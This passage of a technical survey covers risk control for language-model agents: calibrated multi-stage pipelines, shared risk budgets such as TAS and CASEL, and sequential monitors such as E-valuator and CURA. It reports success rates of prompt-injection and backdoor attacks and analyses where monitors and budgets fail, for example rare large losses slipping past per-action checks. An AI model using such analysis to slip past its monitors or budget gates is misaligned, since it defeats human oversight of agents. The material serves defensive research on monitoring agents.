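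The gain also varied. The limit from complete runs was below 10% for all six models on the probing data, but for only one of the six on the denial-of-service data, where the overlap was as low as 0.1%. An audit of n cases will probably contain no joint failure if the overlap is much smaller than 1/n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the audit needs about three divided by the overlap, or about 3,000 cases for an overlap of 0.1%. One joint failure is enough to prove that the overlap is above zero, but proving that the run risk is below 10% is harder. The number of cases required for that grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true risk and the 10% target, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

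For a company that can only audit its stages separately, 0.6% is hardly worth several thousand labelled cases. A company that can audit complete runs may also have the data for joint calibration, which Li recommends wherever possible.

### Correlation from the labels

Li first ran the experiment with a different second stage, in which the agent had to name the attack technique from a public catalogue. A fixed table assigned one technique to each category. The failures of the two stages had an average correlation of 0.78, and the estimated run risk was 37% below the sum. But in all 20,958 cases Li checked, the technique was just another name for the category, so the second stage repeated the first.

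The same thing happens whenever a fine label determines a coarse one, as "Slowloris" determines "denial of service". If the category set contains the category of every variant in the variant set, a miss at the category stage always means a miss at the variant stage. The correlation is real, and a bound based on it would be valid for that pipeline, but the correlation is not evidence of how errors spread in an agent whose stages do different work.

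With the variant stage in place of the table, the average correlation fell to 0.30. It was close to zero on the denial-of-service data and 0.58 on the probing data. Li then tested whether the remaining correlation arose because the same model ran both stages. On the probing data, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model ran both stages or a different model ran each. It dropped to 0.01 when Li shuffled the cases so that the stages no longer processed the same connection. Some connections are hard for every model, so using a different model for each stage would not make the failures independent.

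### A different network

All these guarantees depend on new traffic resembling the calibration traffic. Li calibrated the category stage on one dataset and tested it on the other, in both directions and with all six models. In each of the 12 tests, the prediction set missed the true category in all 2,000 cases. In one direction, two of the models still ranked the correct category first in 77% to 78% of cases, but with less confidence than on the calibration dataset. In one test with another model, a category needed a probability of at least 0.988 to enter the prediction set, but no true category received more than 0.866.

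Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator would notice the problem at once, without waiting for true labels. If the agent hands over every empty set, analysts get much more work, but few decisions are wrong. The exception was one test in which about 4% of the sets were not empty, and all of those lacked the true category. A milder change could be more dangerous, since the model might stay confident while its errors increase. Li tested only the category stage, because the two datasets have different attack variants.

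### Shares of error in a cascade

The sum overstates the risk only because several stages can fail in the same run. That cannot happen in a *model cascade*, where a cheap model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a more expensive one. Since at most one model's answer is accepted, the stages' shares of accepted errors add up exactly to the system's total. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their method on this in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*.

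A stage's share is the number of wrong answers it gives divided by the number of all questions, not only those it answers. Sun and colleagues fix the thresholds and divide the total budget among the stages. They then run the cascade on separate test cases for each stage and use the conformal formula to check the stage's share against its budget. If any stage fails its check, a fallback system chosen in advance replaces the whole cascade.

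The checks show which models exceed their budgets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a total error budget of 30%, the cheapest model's share was 35.4% against a budget of 18.2%. The middle model's share was 21.3% against a budget of 8.1%, and the most expensive model passed.

They also show a drawback of dividing a budget in advance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three shares added up to 18.2%, well within the total budget of 25%. The cascade still failed because the last stage's share was 3.12%, above its budget of 3.07%. That stage made 11 errors in 384 cases and would have passed with 10. The other stages had plenty of budget left, but the last stage couldn't use it because the division was fixed.

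In the main comparison, the total error budget was 45%, which is too high for most uses. The cascade's rate of accepted errors was 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than that of a cascade with a single check on the total, a difference of four to six questions out of 300. The middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks. It got 86.7% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 75.3% for the cascade. The tests therefore show how the accounting works but give no reason to use this particular cascade.

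As with CORA's second model, the loss leaves out some of what the user receives. If no stage is confident enough, the system returns the most confident answer anyway and counts no accepted error, even if the answer is wrong. This happened on only three of the 300 mathematics questions and never on the other benchmarks, but if the fallback answered every question, the loss would count none of the system's errors.

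An agent's steps are not mutually exclusive in this way, since all of them take effect. But each failed run has exactly one *first* failure. Counting each failed run only at the step where it first went wrong would again make the shares add up exactly to the run risk, and the same checks would apply. This would help locate weak steps in a long run, but it would not reduce the data needed, because 50 equal shares of a 5% budget would still need at least 999 cases for each check. Sun and colleagues do not test this approach.

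### Longer runs and runs of unknown length

Li's pipeline has two stages, so its only spanning tree is the single link between them. For three stages, Li only extrapolates from the measured correlation, and nobody has yet tried the tree bound on a real pipeline of that length. The obvious third stage would block or quarantine the suspicious connection, which, unlike attaching another label, changes what the agent sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that also reports experiments, gives this effect as one reason the assumptions behind conformal guarantees are hard to maintain for agents.

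Dividing a budget is harder still if the agent decides when to stop, because an even split requires knowing the number of steps in advance. One option is to plan for the longest run allowed, but splitting a 5% budget over 200 steps leaves only 0.025% for each, even if most runs end after ten. Another is to give step k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the run. Step 1 then gets 2.5%, but step 50 gets about 0.002%, and calibrating step 50 would take at least 50,999 cases that reached it.

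Every complete run has a worst score, whatever its length, so joint calibration could in principle handle an agent whose runs vary in length, provided old and new runs have the same mix of lengths. The guarantee would hold only on average over that mix. A 5% error budget could be met, for example, if half the runs were short and failed 1% of the time while the other half were long and failed 9% of the time. The robot planner, PASC, Li's pipeline and the cascade all fix the number of stages beforehand, so their experiments don't measure how much failure rates would differ between short and long runs.

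## Workflows that spend a shared risk budget

When a risk budget is divided among steps in advance, one step can't use what another leaves unspent, as happened in Sun and colleagues' cascade. The alternative is a single budget for the whole run. Each action reduces it, and the gate compares the next action's risk with what remains. This also works when nobody knows how many steps the run will take.

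### Budgets in control and planning

The cumulative budget comes from *constrained Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states and actions, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version gives each action a safety cost as well as a reward. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total safety cost within a budget. The standard source is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several aims, such as keeping delays and losses low while maximising throughput.

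That budget is an average over runs, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, stresses that it does not guarantee safety on any one run. A policy with a budget of 1 may use none in 99 runs and 100 in the next, and still meet the budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore make the remaining budget part of the state. Each safety cost reduces it, and training imposes a prohibitive penalty if it falls below zero. Because training optimizes over the whole run, the policy can learn to save some of the budget for later.

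Risk allocation, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, divides a probability of failure instead. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates it with a racing car that may have at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. An equal safety margin everywhere wastes risk on the straights, where driving close to the wall saves no time, so a good driver keeps a wide margin there and a narrow one at the corner. By the union bound, the risk can be split in any way between parts of the track, as long as the shares add up to no more than 0.1%. In a test with a 3% limit in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true risk far below the limit, while optimised shares brought it close.

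Ono and colleagues criticise constrained decision processes for limiting only an expected cost, not the probability of failure. The criticism matters less if the cost counts harmful events, because keeping the expected count at or below 0.05 also keeps the probability of any harm at or below 5%. A limit on a cost with an arbitrary scale doesn't translate into a probability in this way.

### A task with two payments

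Suppose paying the household bills takes 20 steps. Eighteen are trivial, each with a 0.05% chance of harm, and steps 10 and 20 are payments, each with a 2% chance. The total is 4.9%, just within a run budget of 5%. Assume the gate knows these probabilities and the agent skips any step the gate blocks.

Equal shares give every step 0.25%. Unequal shares could give each trivial step 0.05% and each payment 2.05%. A shared budget lets an action through if its risk fits within what remains. A shared budget with a reserve also holds back enough for the steps still planned. The table gives the steps that each rule blocks:

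| Rule | Run as planned | Step 3 opens an unfamiliar link, with a 1% risk | First payment has a 1% risk, second 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Both payments | Link and both payments | Both payments |
| Unequal shares | None | Link | Second payment |
| Shared budget | None | Second payment | None |
| Shared budget with reserve | None | Link | None |

Splitting the risk budget equally blocks both payments, even though the whole run is within budget. Unequal shares fix this, but unlike a shared budget, they can't adjust when the first payment turns out safer than expected and the second riskier.

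Its weakness is that it can allow an optional action early and leave too little of the risk budget for a necessary one later. At step 3, almost the full 5% is still available, so the gate lets the agent open the optional link. By step 20 the agent has used 3.85%, and the remaining 1.15% is too little to allow the required electricity bill payment.

A reserve solves this if somebody knows at step 3 that two payments are coming. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a related method from reinforcement learning, which works out in advance whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely and removes actions that would leave too little. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit for the next action from the budget and number of steps remaining. Both methods are harder to apply to an assistant that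 chooses each step as it goes.

### Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a shared budget to language-model agents. Its method, TAS, keeps a state consisting of the user's request, everything the agent has done and observed so far, and the accumulated cost. The remaining budget is the total of 20 points minus the accumulated cost.

Rules based on the tool's name and arguments give each step a first cost. The risk level sets a base of 0.5 to 12 points. The rules multiply it by 0.8 for an action that only reads, 1.8 for one that sends and 2.2 for one that is irreversible, and by another 1.8 if the target is outside the organisation. Personal data and alarming words in the tool's name add more. For the household assistant, the rules give roughly:

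| Action | Rule-based cost |
|---|---|
| Search the inbox | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Make a payment | at least 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 |
| Send an email outside | at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9 |

Under these rules alone, the agent could never make two payments in one run, and a single outside email would exceed the full risk budget. GPT-5 mini also rates each step, and TAS combines this rating with the rule-based risk score, so the final score may be lower.

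Before an action goes ahead, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for it from the agent's model and calculates the cost of each. It then takes a weighted average of the highest costs, from the 95th percentile up, and compares this with the remaining budget:

- If the tail average is below the remaining budget, the agent proceeds.
- If the two are equal, the agent proceeds and the run then stops.
- If the tail average is higher, TAS rejects the action, returns to the state before it and samples a different action. After a few failed retries, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the run.

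The second outcome must be rare, since it requires an exact tie.

TAS uses the tail average because an ordinary average can hide a rare, large loss. Suppose 198 of the 200 sampled outputs have zero loss, but two send private data to a stranger and have a loss of 80 points each. The average loss is 0.8, while the tail average is about 15. With 10 points left in the budget, a gate that used the average would allow the action, and TAS would reject it.

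Tail measures come from finance. *Expected shortfall* is the plain average of the worst 5% of losses. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, generalised it to *spectral risk measures*, which can give worse outcomes more weight. He proved that such a weighted average is coherent only if the weights never fall as the losses get worse. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. *Value at risk*, a common alternative, is not coherent, because it measures only where the worst 5% begins, not how bad the losses get beyond that point. In the example, value at risk would be zero.

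### Results on three benchmarks

Pan and colleagues compared TAS with eleven other defences. On Agent Security Bench, attackers put instructions directly into the prompt, hide them in content the agent reads, or plant a backdoor. Agent-SafetyBench gives a general safety score between 0 and 1. AgentDojo is the benchmark Yu and colleagues used to test their data-leak gate. The first four rows are averages over four models, and the best other defence varies by row.

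| Test | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Hidden attacks that succeeded | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor attacks that succeeded | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |
| Agent-SafetyBench score | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | 47.5% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

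The AgentDojo results are the most impressive because TAS preserved the agent's usefulness. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 63% of tasks with TAS, 57% with no defence, and only 10% with the defence that came closest to TAS at resisting attacks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 76% with TAS and 50% with the closest defence. The two open models completed only about one task in ten with or without TAS, so we can learn little from their results on this benchmark. TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

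The tail measure seems to matter. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with an overall average, direct attacks succeeded 78.9% of the time, about as often as with no defence. In another test, removing the extra weight on worse outcomes raised the success rate from 45.2% to 62.5%. This result is harder to believe, because with their settings the weighting can increase the tail average by at most 2.5%. The test probably changed something else too.

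No experiment compares the shared budget with a separate limit for each step while assigning the same risk points to each action. Pan and colleagues did test TAS without the budget, but that version had nothing to stop a high-risk action, and direct attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time. Since one dangerous call can use more than 20 points, a fixed limit of 20 points per step might achieve much of the improvement.

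The paper also reports a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 4% for TAS on AgentDojo, but these rates don't measure how accurately TAS identifies risky steps. They match the share of tasks the system failed to complete and the share of attacks that succeeded. The paper gives even the undefended agent, which doesn't flag anything, a false positive rate of 43%, which matches its share of failed tasks.

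### Small risks that never reduce the budget

Pan and colleagues aim to keep the tail risk of the whole run within 20 points, but checking one action at a time does not ensure this. An action that loses 80 points in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise has a tail average of about 15, so it passes the check when none of the budget has been spent. In 99% of cases it then loses nothing, and the whole budget remains for the next such action. Over 20 of these actions, 18% of runs lose 80 points, so the average loss in the worst 5% of runs is 80, four times the budget.

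The check also doesn't reserve any budget for later steps. In Sauté RL, training can teach the agent to save budget, but TAS only checks whether the next action fits within what remains. As in the two-payment example, it can approve an optional action and later reject a necessary one, which leaves the job partly done.

Even if the budget worked as intended, it would not cap the chance of harm, because its points are not probabilities. On Agent Security Bench, 45% of direct attacks succeeded despite the budget. Pan and colleagues chose the 20 points by comparing safety and usefulness under direct attacks, rather than by using a calibration set to get a guarantee for new runs.

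### Charges that are probabilities

A shared budget can limit the chance of harm over a whole run if no charge understates the risk of the action it covers. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves this for an agent that creates helper agents. A helper uses none of the budget while it works in a sandbox where it can't cause the specified harm. Only permission for an irreversible action draws on the budget, and the charge must be at least the probability that the action causes harm, given everything known at that point. If the charges in a run never total more than 5%, the chance of any harm is at most 5%, however many helpers there are and however their risks depend on each other.

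Wang notes that a monitor's score does not meet this condition by itself, even if the monitor is right on average. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless, the other half each have a 2% chance of harm, and the monitor estimates a 1% chance for every action. If the agent seeks permission only for difficult actions, and these are the ones with a 2% chance of harm, a 5% budget allows five of them. If the five are independent, the true chance that at least one causes harm is 9.6%.

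*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) extends the shared account to many agents. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents had a combined loss limit of $250,000, and a price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once. Separate checks approved every order, and total exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared account kept exposure at about half the limit, but once the budget was used up, ordinary orders had to wait until the next period.

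The account depended heavily on correct charges. When charges were set at half the correct amount, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without any warning from the account. At four times the correct amount, the agents stayed safe, but only 5% of the proposed value went through.

### CASEL

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use risk estimates to decide how closely to check each action. CASEL estimates the probability p that an action is wrong and its consequence c, from 0 to 1, if it is. It then chooses the response with the lowest total of

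γ × p × c + λ × computing cost + μ × cost of involving a person

where γ is the share of errors that remain after the response, and λ and μ weight the two costs. The simulation assumes that verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. A sandbox is available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences. With λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, three actions that are each 20% likely to be wrong get different responses:

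| Action | Consequence | Execute directly | Verify | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | n/a | n/a |
| Edit a calendar entry | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | n/a |
| Transfer money | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | n/a | **0.06** |

Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 sets of 6,000 runs, each with 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A run counted as harmful if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong. All the rules below except "no checks" used the same amount of computation. Figures are in percent.

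| Rule | Harmful runs | Tasks completed | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8 | 29.5 | 0 |
| Check the likeliest errors first | 14.8 | 48.8 | 6.9 |
| Check the gravest consequences first | 4.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Check the highest p × c first | 5.8 | 46.3 | 12.6 |
| CASEL | 7.0 | 47.0 | 8.7 |
| CASEL with a run budget | 11.8 | 45.8 | 4.3 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes from considering consequences at all. Ranking actions by p × c prevented slightly more harmful runs than CASEL did. CASEL's main advantage was needing about 30% fewer approvals. The results also depend on how effective the checks are assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed effectiveness, CASEL's rate of harmful runs rose to 21%.

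Adding a run budget made CASEL less safe. The budgeted version adds up p × c for the actions it executes directly, and responds more strictly to any action that would push the total above 0.08. Late in a run, when the budget is nearly used up, even low-risk actions get checks that use a lot of computation. With the same total computation, this leaves less for checking dangerous actions. The budgeted version also sent fewer actions to a person for approval, which explains part of the increase in harm, since the two versions did about equally well when they sent the same share.

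The budget would limit the expected harm from directly executed actions if every charge were at least as large as the action's true expected harm. But a calibrated estimate is often too low for a particular action, and the charges were too low for 54% of the directly executed steps. Most of these errors cancelled out, and the realised harm exceeded the budget by only 2%. A larger problem was that the budget didn't count the harm that remained after verification, sandboxing or approval, which made up about half of all harm in the simulation.

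## Stopping a failing run early with a sequential test

A budget gate assesses the next action, but step scores can also show that the whole run is heading for failure. An operator who sees this at step 5 can stop the run and avoid paying for another 25 steps. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) introduce a method that uses a scorer's ratings to decide when to stop a run, and limits how often it stops one that would have succeeded. They revised the paper in May 2026, and in July Schirmer and colleagues compared the method with a much simpler one.

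### The density ratio

E-valuator tests the null hypothesis that a run's scores come from the distribution that successful runs produce, against the alternative that they come from the distribution that failing runs produce. A run succeeds if its final answer is correct. After each step, the scorer rates how likely the run is to succeed, so higher scores are better here.

The evidence against the null hypothesis after t steps is the *density ratio*

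M_t = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far)

where p₀ is the probability density of those scores in failing runs and p₁ is their density in successful runs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 past runs succeeded and 400 failed, and the scores are simply "high" or "low". The pattern high, low, low opened 12 of the successful runs (2%) and 80 of the failing ones (20%). A new run that starts this way has a ratio of 10.

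The ratio behaves like the sceptic's stake in the household bills example. Each pattern of scores occurs in successful runs with probability p₁, so averaging the ratio over these runs cancels p₁ and leaves the sum of p₀ over all patterns, which is 1. The same holds for each further step given the earlier ones, even if the steps depend on each other. By Ville's inequality, at most 5% of successful runs ever reach a ratio of 20.

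Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so counting patterns doesn't work. But Bayes' rule gives the same ratio in another form:

M_t = (chance of failure / chance of success, given the scores so far) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail)

In the example, 80 of the 92 runs with the pattern failed and 12 succeeded, and (80/12) × (600/400) is again 10. E-valuator therefore trains a classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from all the scores up to that step. In most experiments, the classifier is a logistic regression.

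Because the test corrects for the overall success rate, an alarm threshold of 20 is reached when the estimated chance of success falls to 7% if 60% of runs succeed, but to 31% if 90% do. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example of what can happen without this correction. A scorer rates 99% of runs at 0.005 and the rest at 0.5, and both ratings are accurate. Someone who wants at most 1% false alarms stops every run rated below 0.01. Out of 100,000 runs, 995 would have succeeded, and the rule stops 495 of them, or about half.

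A run's length also counts as evidence. The classifier for step 10 is trained only on runs that reach step 10, while the overall success rate comes from all runs. If 60% of all runs succeed but only 30% of those that reach step 10 do, a run at step 10 already has a ratio of 3.5 in favor of failure, even if its scores are uninformative.

Many other e-processes would also keep false alarms within the limit, including one that always equals 1. Sadhuka and colleagues chose the density ratio, p₀/p₁, because its logarithm grows fastest, on average, in failing runs. For a single observation, the other relevant candidates can be written as q/p₁, where q is some other distribution. In failing runs, the expected logarithm of q/p₁ is lower than that of p₀/p₁ by the average of log(p₀/q), which is never negative. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) gives the same answer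 for any null hypothesis that consists of one distribution. To extend the result to a whole sequence of steps, Sadhuka and colleagues rely on a textbook, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

If an agent's true flag rate is 55% of steps, the sceptic's bet tuned to 55% needs roughly five steps to reach 20, while the bet tuned to 20% needs roughly nine. However, the bet that grows fastest on average over many steps won't necessarily raise the most alarms in a run of only three steps.

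### Two thresholds

Setting the alarm at 1/α guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α only if the ratio is the true one, and an error in the classifier can push the rate above α. Suppose an agent succeeds in 26% of its runs and α = 5%. The alarm sounds when the estimated chance of success drops to 1.7%. If the true chance at that point is 4%, the true ratio is only 8.4, and Ville's inequality guarantees only that at most 12% of successful runs will reach that ratio.

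The same threshold can also be needlessly strict because it allows for runs of unlimited length. Most agents finish after a few steps, before the ratio has had time to grow.

E-valuator's other threshold deals with both problems. It uses the half of the calibration runs that the classifiers have not seen, and takes the highest estimated ratio from each successful run, just as joint calibration takes the worst stage score from each run. The method then sets the threshold so that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will exceed it. Poor ratio estimates make the monitor miss more failures, but they can no longer break this limit.

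Suppose α = δ = 5% and the threshold is the highest of n such numbers. The threshold is too low only if all n runs fall below the true 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so the minimum is again 59 runs. With at least 93 runs, the second-highest number can be used instead. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, using the highest number requires at least 299 runs. With too few runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) already gives the formula for the minimum, log δ / log(1 − α) rounded up.

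Only successful runs in the threshold half count toward the 59. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time therefore needs about 450 labelled runs in total, since the other half are used to train the classifiers. At a 90% success rate, about 130 runs are enough, but only six or seven of the runs used to train the classifiers will be failures.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited monitors that read a model's internal activations. One test, on a web-based customer management system, had 23 independent groups of safe runs for calibration, below the minimum of 29 needed even for a 10% limit on false alarms. The monitor raised no alarms, and Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success.

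In another of Gao's tests, 100 safe cases from AgentDojo were enough to certify a threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms, but the monitor then raised false alarms on 18.7% of new safe cases. If nothing had changed between the two sets, the chance of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%.

### False alarms and missed failures

Like the sceptic's alarm, both thresholds limit only how often the monitor stops a good run. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy this guarantee while missing every failing run.

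Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are going to fail, the false-alarm limit is 10%, and the monitor catches 40% of failures. It stops 40 failing runs and may also stop up to 90 good ones. The other 60 failing runs continue to the end, so if "failure" means harm, 6% of all runs still end in harm. An operator whose risk budget allows harm in 5% of runs would exceed it, and could not have learned this in advance from the guarantee.

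A scorer that ranks runs well may still catch very few unsafe runs when false alarms are strictly limited. One of Gao's AgentDojo monitors ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time. Gao grouped ten attempts at each task into one case and set the threshold to allow false alarms on at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

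To limit missed failures, one can swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the evidence against it is p₁/p₀, the inverse of the earlier ratio. The monitor clears the run when this ratio reaches 20. If the ratio is correct, at most 5% of failing runs are ever cleared. A person has to review every run that isn't cleared, which can include many good runs. For example, if 90% of runs succeed, the monitor clears a run only when its estimated chance of success reaches 99.4%. The swapped test also can't identify a failing run early, since a run that hasn't been cleared at step 5 may still be cleared at step 8.

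Schirmer and colleagues keep the early alarm but calibrate it on failing runs. They look for the least sensitive threshold that still catches a target share of those runs, such as 95%. On mathematics problems, this kept the share of failing runs it missed within the chosen limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when that limit was strict, especially for the more accurate of their two models.

Both approaches need many labelled failing runs. By the same arithmetic as before, a 5% limit on missed detections at 95% confidence requires 59 failing runs. These are easy to collect if failure means a wrong answer, but if it means harm and 1% of runs are harmful, finding 59 takes about 5,900 runs. Testers can produce harmful runs on purpose, but the limit then applies only to the kinds of harm they thought to produce.

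Abraham Wald's sequential test limits both false alarms and missed failures by collecting evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check whether an updated agent has become worse. To tell a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with error limits of 5% and 10%, it needs about 52 trials on average if the agent has not become worse and 34 if it has. A tester can always run another trial, but a monitor can't add steps to a run, so many runs would end before the evidence reached either boundary.

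### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents, on mathematics problems and on general, medical and academic questions. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored their runs after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasons step by step, and a model trained to check reasoning steps scored it. The scorers were mediocre, ranking a successful run above a failing one 59% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers calibrated E-valuator on 20% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, over 50 random splits.

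Both thresholds kept false alarms within the limit on the question and mathematics datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the results at a limit of 50% were:

| Method | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's probability, recalibrated | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |

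The table shows that the 1/α threshold stops far fewer good runs than the limit allows, although few operators would accept a limit as high as 50%. The gap is even larger for shorter runs. On the medical questions, where runs averaged 2.4 steps instead of 4.7, the threshold stopped only 4.5% of good runs at the same 50% limit.

The first version of the paper also included online chess games, with a chess engine as the scorer and a win for White as "success". The two thresholds performed about equally well on these games, which often last more than 50 moves. At strict limits, however, the 1/α threshold produced too many false alarms, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratio late in long games.

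They also report that stopping runs early can keep up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, it reduced accuracy from 58% to 50%, which is 86% of the original, and used 81% of the tokens.

The monitor's gain is small. Skipping 19% of the problems at random would also use about 81% of the tokens and keep about 81% of the accuracy, so the monitor adds five percentage points of accuracy to that. The raw and recalibrated scores stopped failing runs so late that they needed more than 95% of the tokens to keep 86% of the accuracy, which is worse than random skipping.

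### A single threshold on the raw score

The calibrated threshold works for any number computed from the scores, so the density ratio may not be necessary. Schirmer and colleagues left it out of their monitor, described earlier, which raises an alarm the first time the raw score drops below a calibrated threshold. They compared this monitor with both versions of E-valuator, using the same scores and calibration data.

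The MATH experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The single threshold with a high-probability guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator did with its calibrated threshold, and it raised alarms much earlier than either version of E-valuator.

The 1/α version exceeded its limit on Mistral at α = 5% and α = 10%, possibly because Mistral's success rate is low. With a low success rate, as in the 26% example above, the alarm depends on whether the classifier can tell a 2% chance of success from a 4% chance. A logistic regression fitted to a modest number of runs is unlikely to be accurate at such low probabilities.

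Two further tests used harmful content. In one, people tried over several turns to talk a model into harmful answers, and Llama Guard, a general safety filter, scored the conversation after each turn. In the other, a small model trained on the same dataset scored individual answers word by word. Every monitor kept false alarms within the limit. E-valuator with the calibrated threshold caught the most harm in the conversations, while the single thresholds caught the most in the individual answers. The choice of scorer mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers with the small model's scores, but never reached 80% with Llama Guard's.

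Results in the revised E-valuator paper suggest the opposite. It adds a baseline called the "PAC verifier", which seems to be the raw score with the same kind of calibrated threshold. This baseline caught no more failing runs than E-valuator on any of the three datasets in that comparison. On HotpotQA at a 40% limit, failing runs lasted 4.3 steps on average with the baseline and 3.2 with E-valuator.

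Part of the disagreement about speed may come from how the two groups measure it. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failing runs that the monitor catches, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues appear to average over all failing runs. Suppose there are 100 failing runs of ten steps each. Monitor A catches 50 of them at step 5. Monitor B catches the same 50 at step 5 and another 30 at step 9. B's average alarm comes at step 6.5, later than A's at step 5. But the average failing run lasts 7.2 steps under B and 7.5 under A, because B stops 30 runs that A misses. The difference in averaging can't be the whole explanation, since on MATH the monitors caught similar numbers of failures.

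None of these tests involves an agent that can do lasting damage. Their results suggest trying the single threshold before the other method. It needs no classifiers, and all the calibration runs can be used to set it.

### Many weak signals

Accumulating evidence should help when a failing run shows many small signs of trouble but no single alarming one. Suppose a scorer judges each step separately and flags 10% of steps in good runs and 55% in failing runs, independently and with the same score for every flag. In runs of 20 steps, stopping at the first flag would be useless because it would stop 88% of good runs, and a threshold above that score would never stop any run. Stopping at the fifth flag would stop more than 99% of failing runs and about 4% of good ones.

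The advantage disappears if the scorer reads the whole run so far and returns the true chance of success given everything in it, because its earlier scores then add nothing to its latest one. The density ratio becomes a fixed function of the latest score, so an alarm on the ratio is equivalent to a single threshold on the score. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama Guard both read the run or conversation up to the current step. They are far from perfect, so their earlier scores may still add some information, but probably not much. This would explain why the simple monitor did so well against E-valuator.

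*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested accumulation on signals that really are weak. The study ran an agent that operates a desktop computer on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 of them and declared success at the end of 64 of those failures. At each step, CURA adds up six measurements, including how much text the agent writes, whether phrases such as "try again" occur in its reasoning, and whether the screen still shows anything new. It doesn't use a language model to judge the run. A single "try again" is weak evidence of failure, since 45% of successful runs also contained such phrases.

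At each step, CURA adds the step's total to a running sum called CUSUM, subtracts a small constant, and resets the sum to zero if it would become negative. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard form, in which each step contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, to detect when a model's reasoning becomes confident. The reset speeds up the detection of trouble that starts late. After ten steps without a flag, raising the alarm would take two flags in a row instead of six if the sceptic's stake could never fall below 1.

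But the reset also removes the protection of Ville's inequality. Two flags in a row occur in 36% of good runs of fifty steps, far more than the 5% that an alarm at 20 is supposed to allow. Kumar and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on complete successful runs, with a high-probability guarantee like that of E-valuator's second threshold. They compared CURA with two simpler alarms, one that accumulates only the amount of text and one that goes off after a fixed number of steps. The table gives the share of failing runs caught:

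| False-alarm limit | CURA | Amount of text | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
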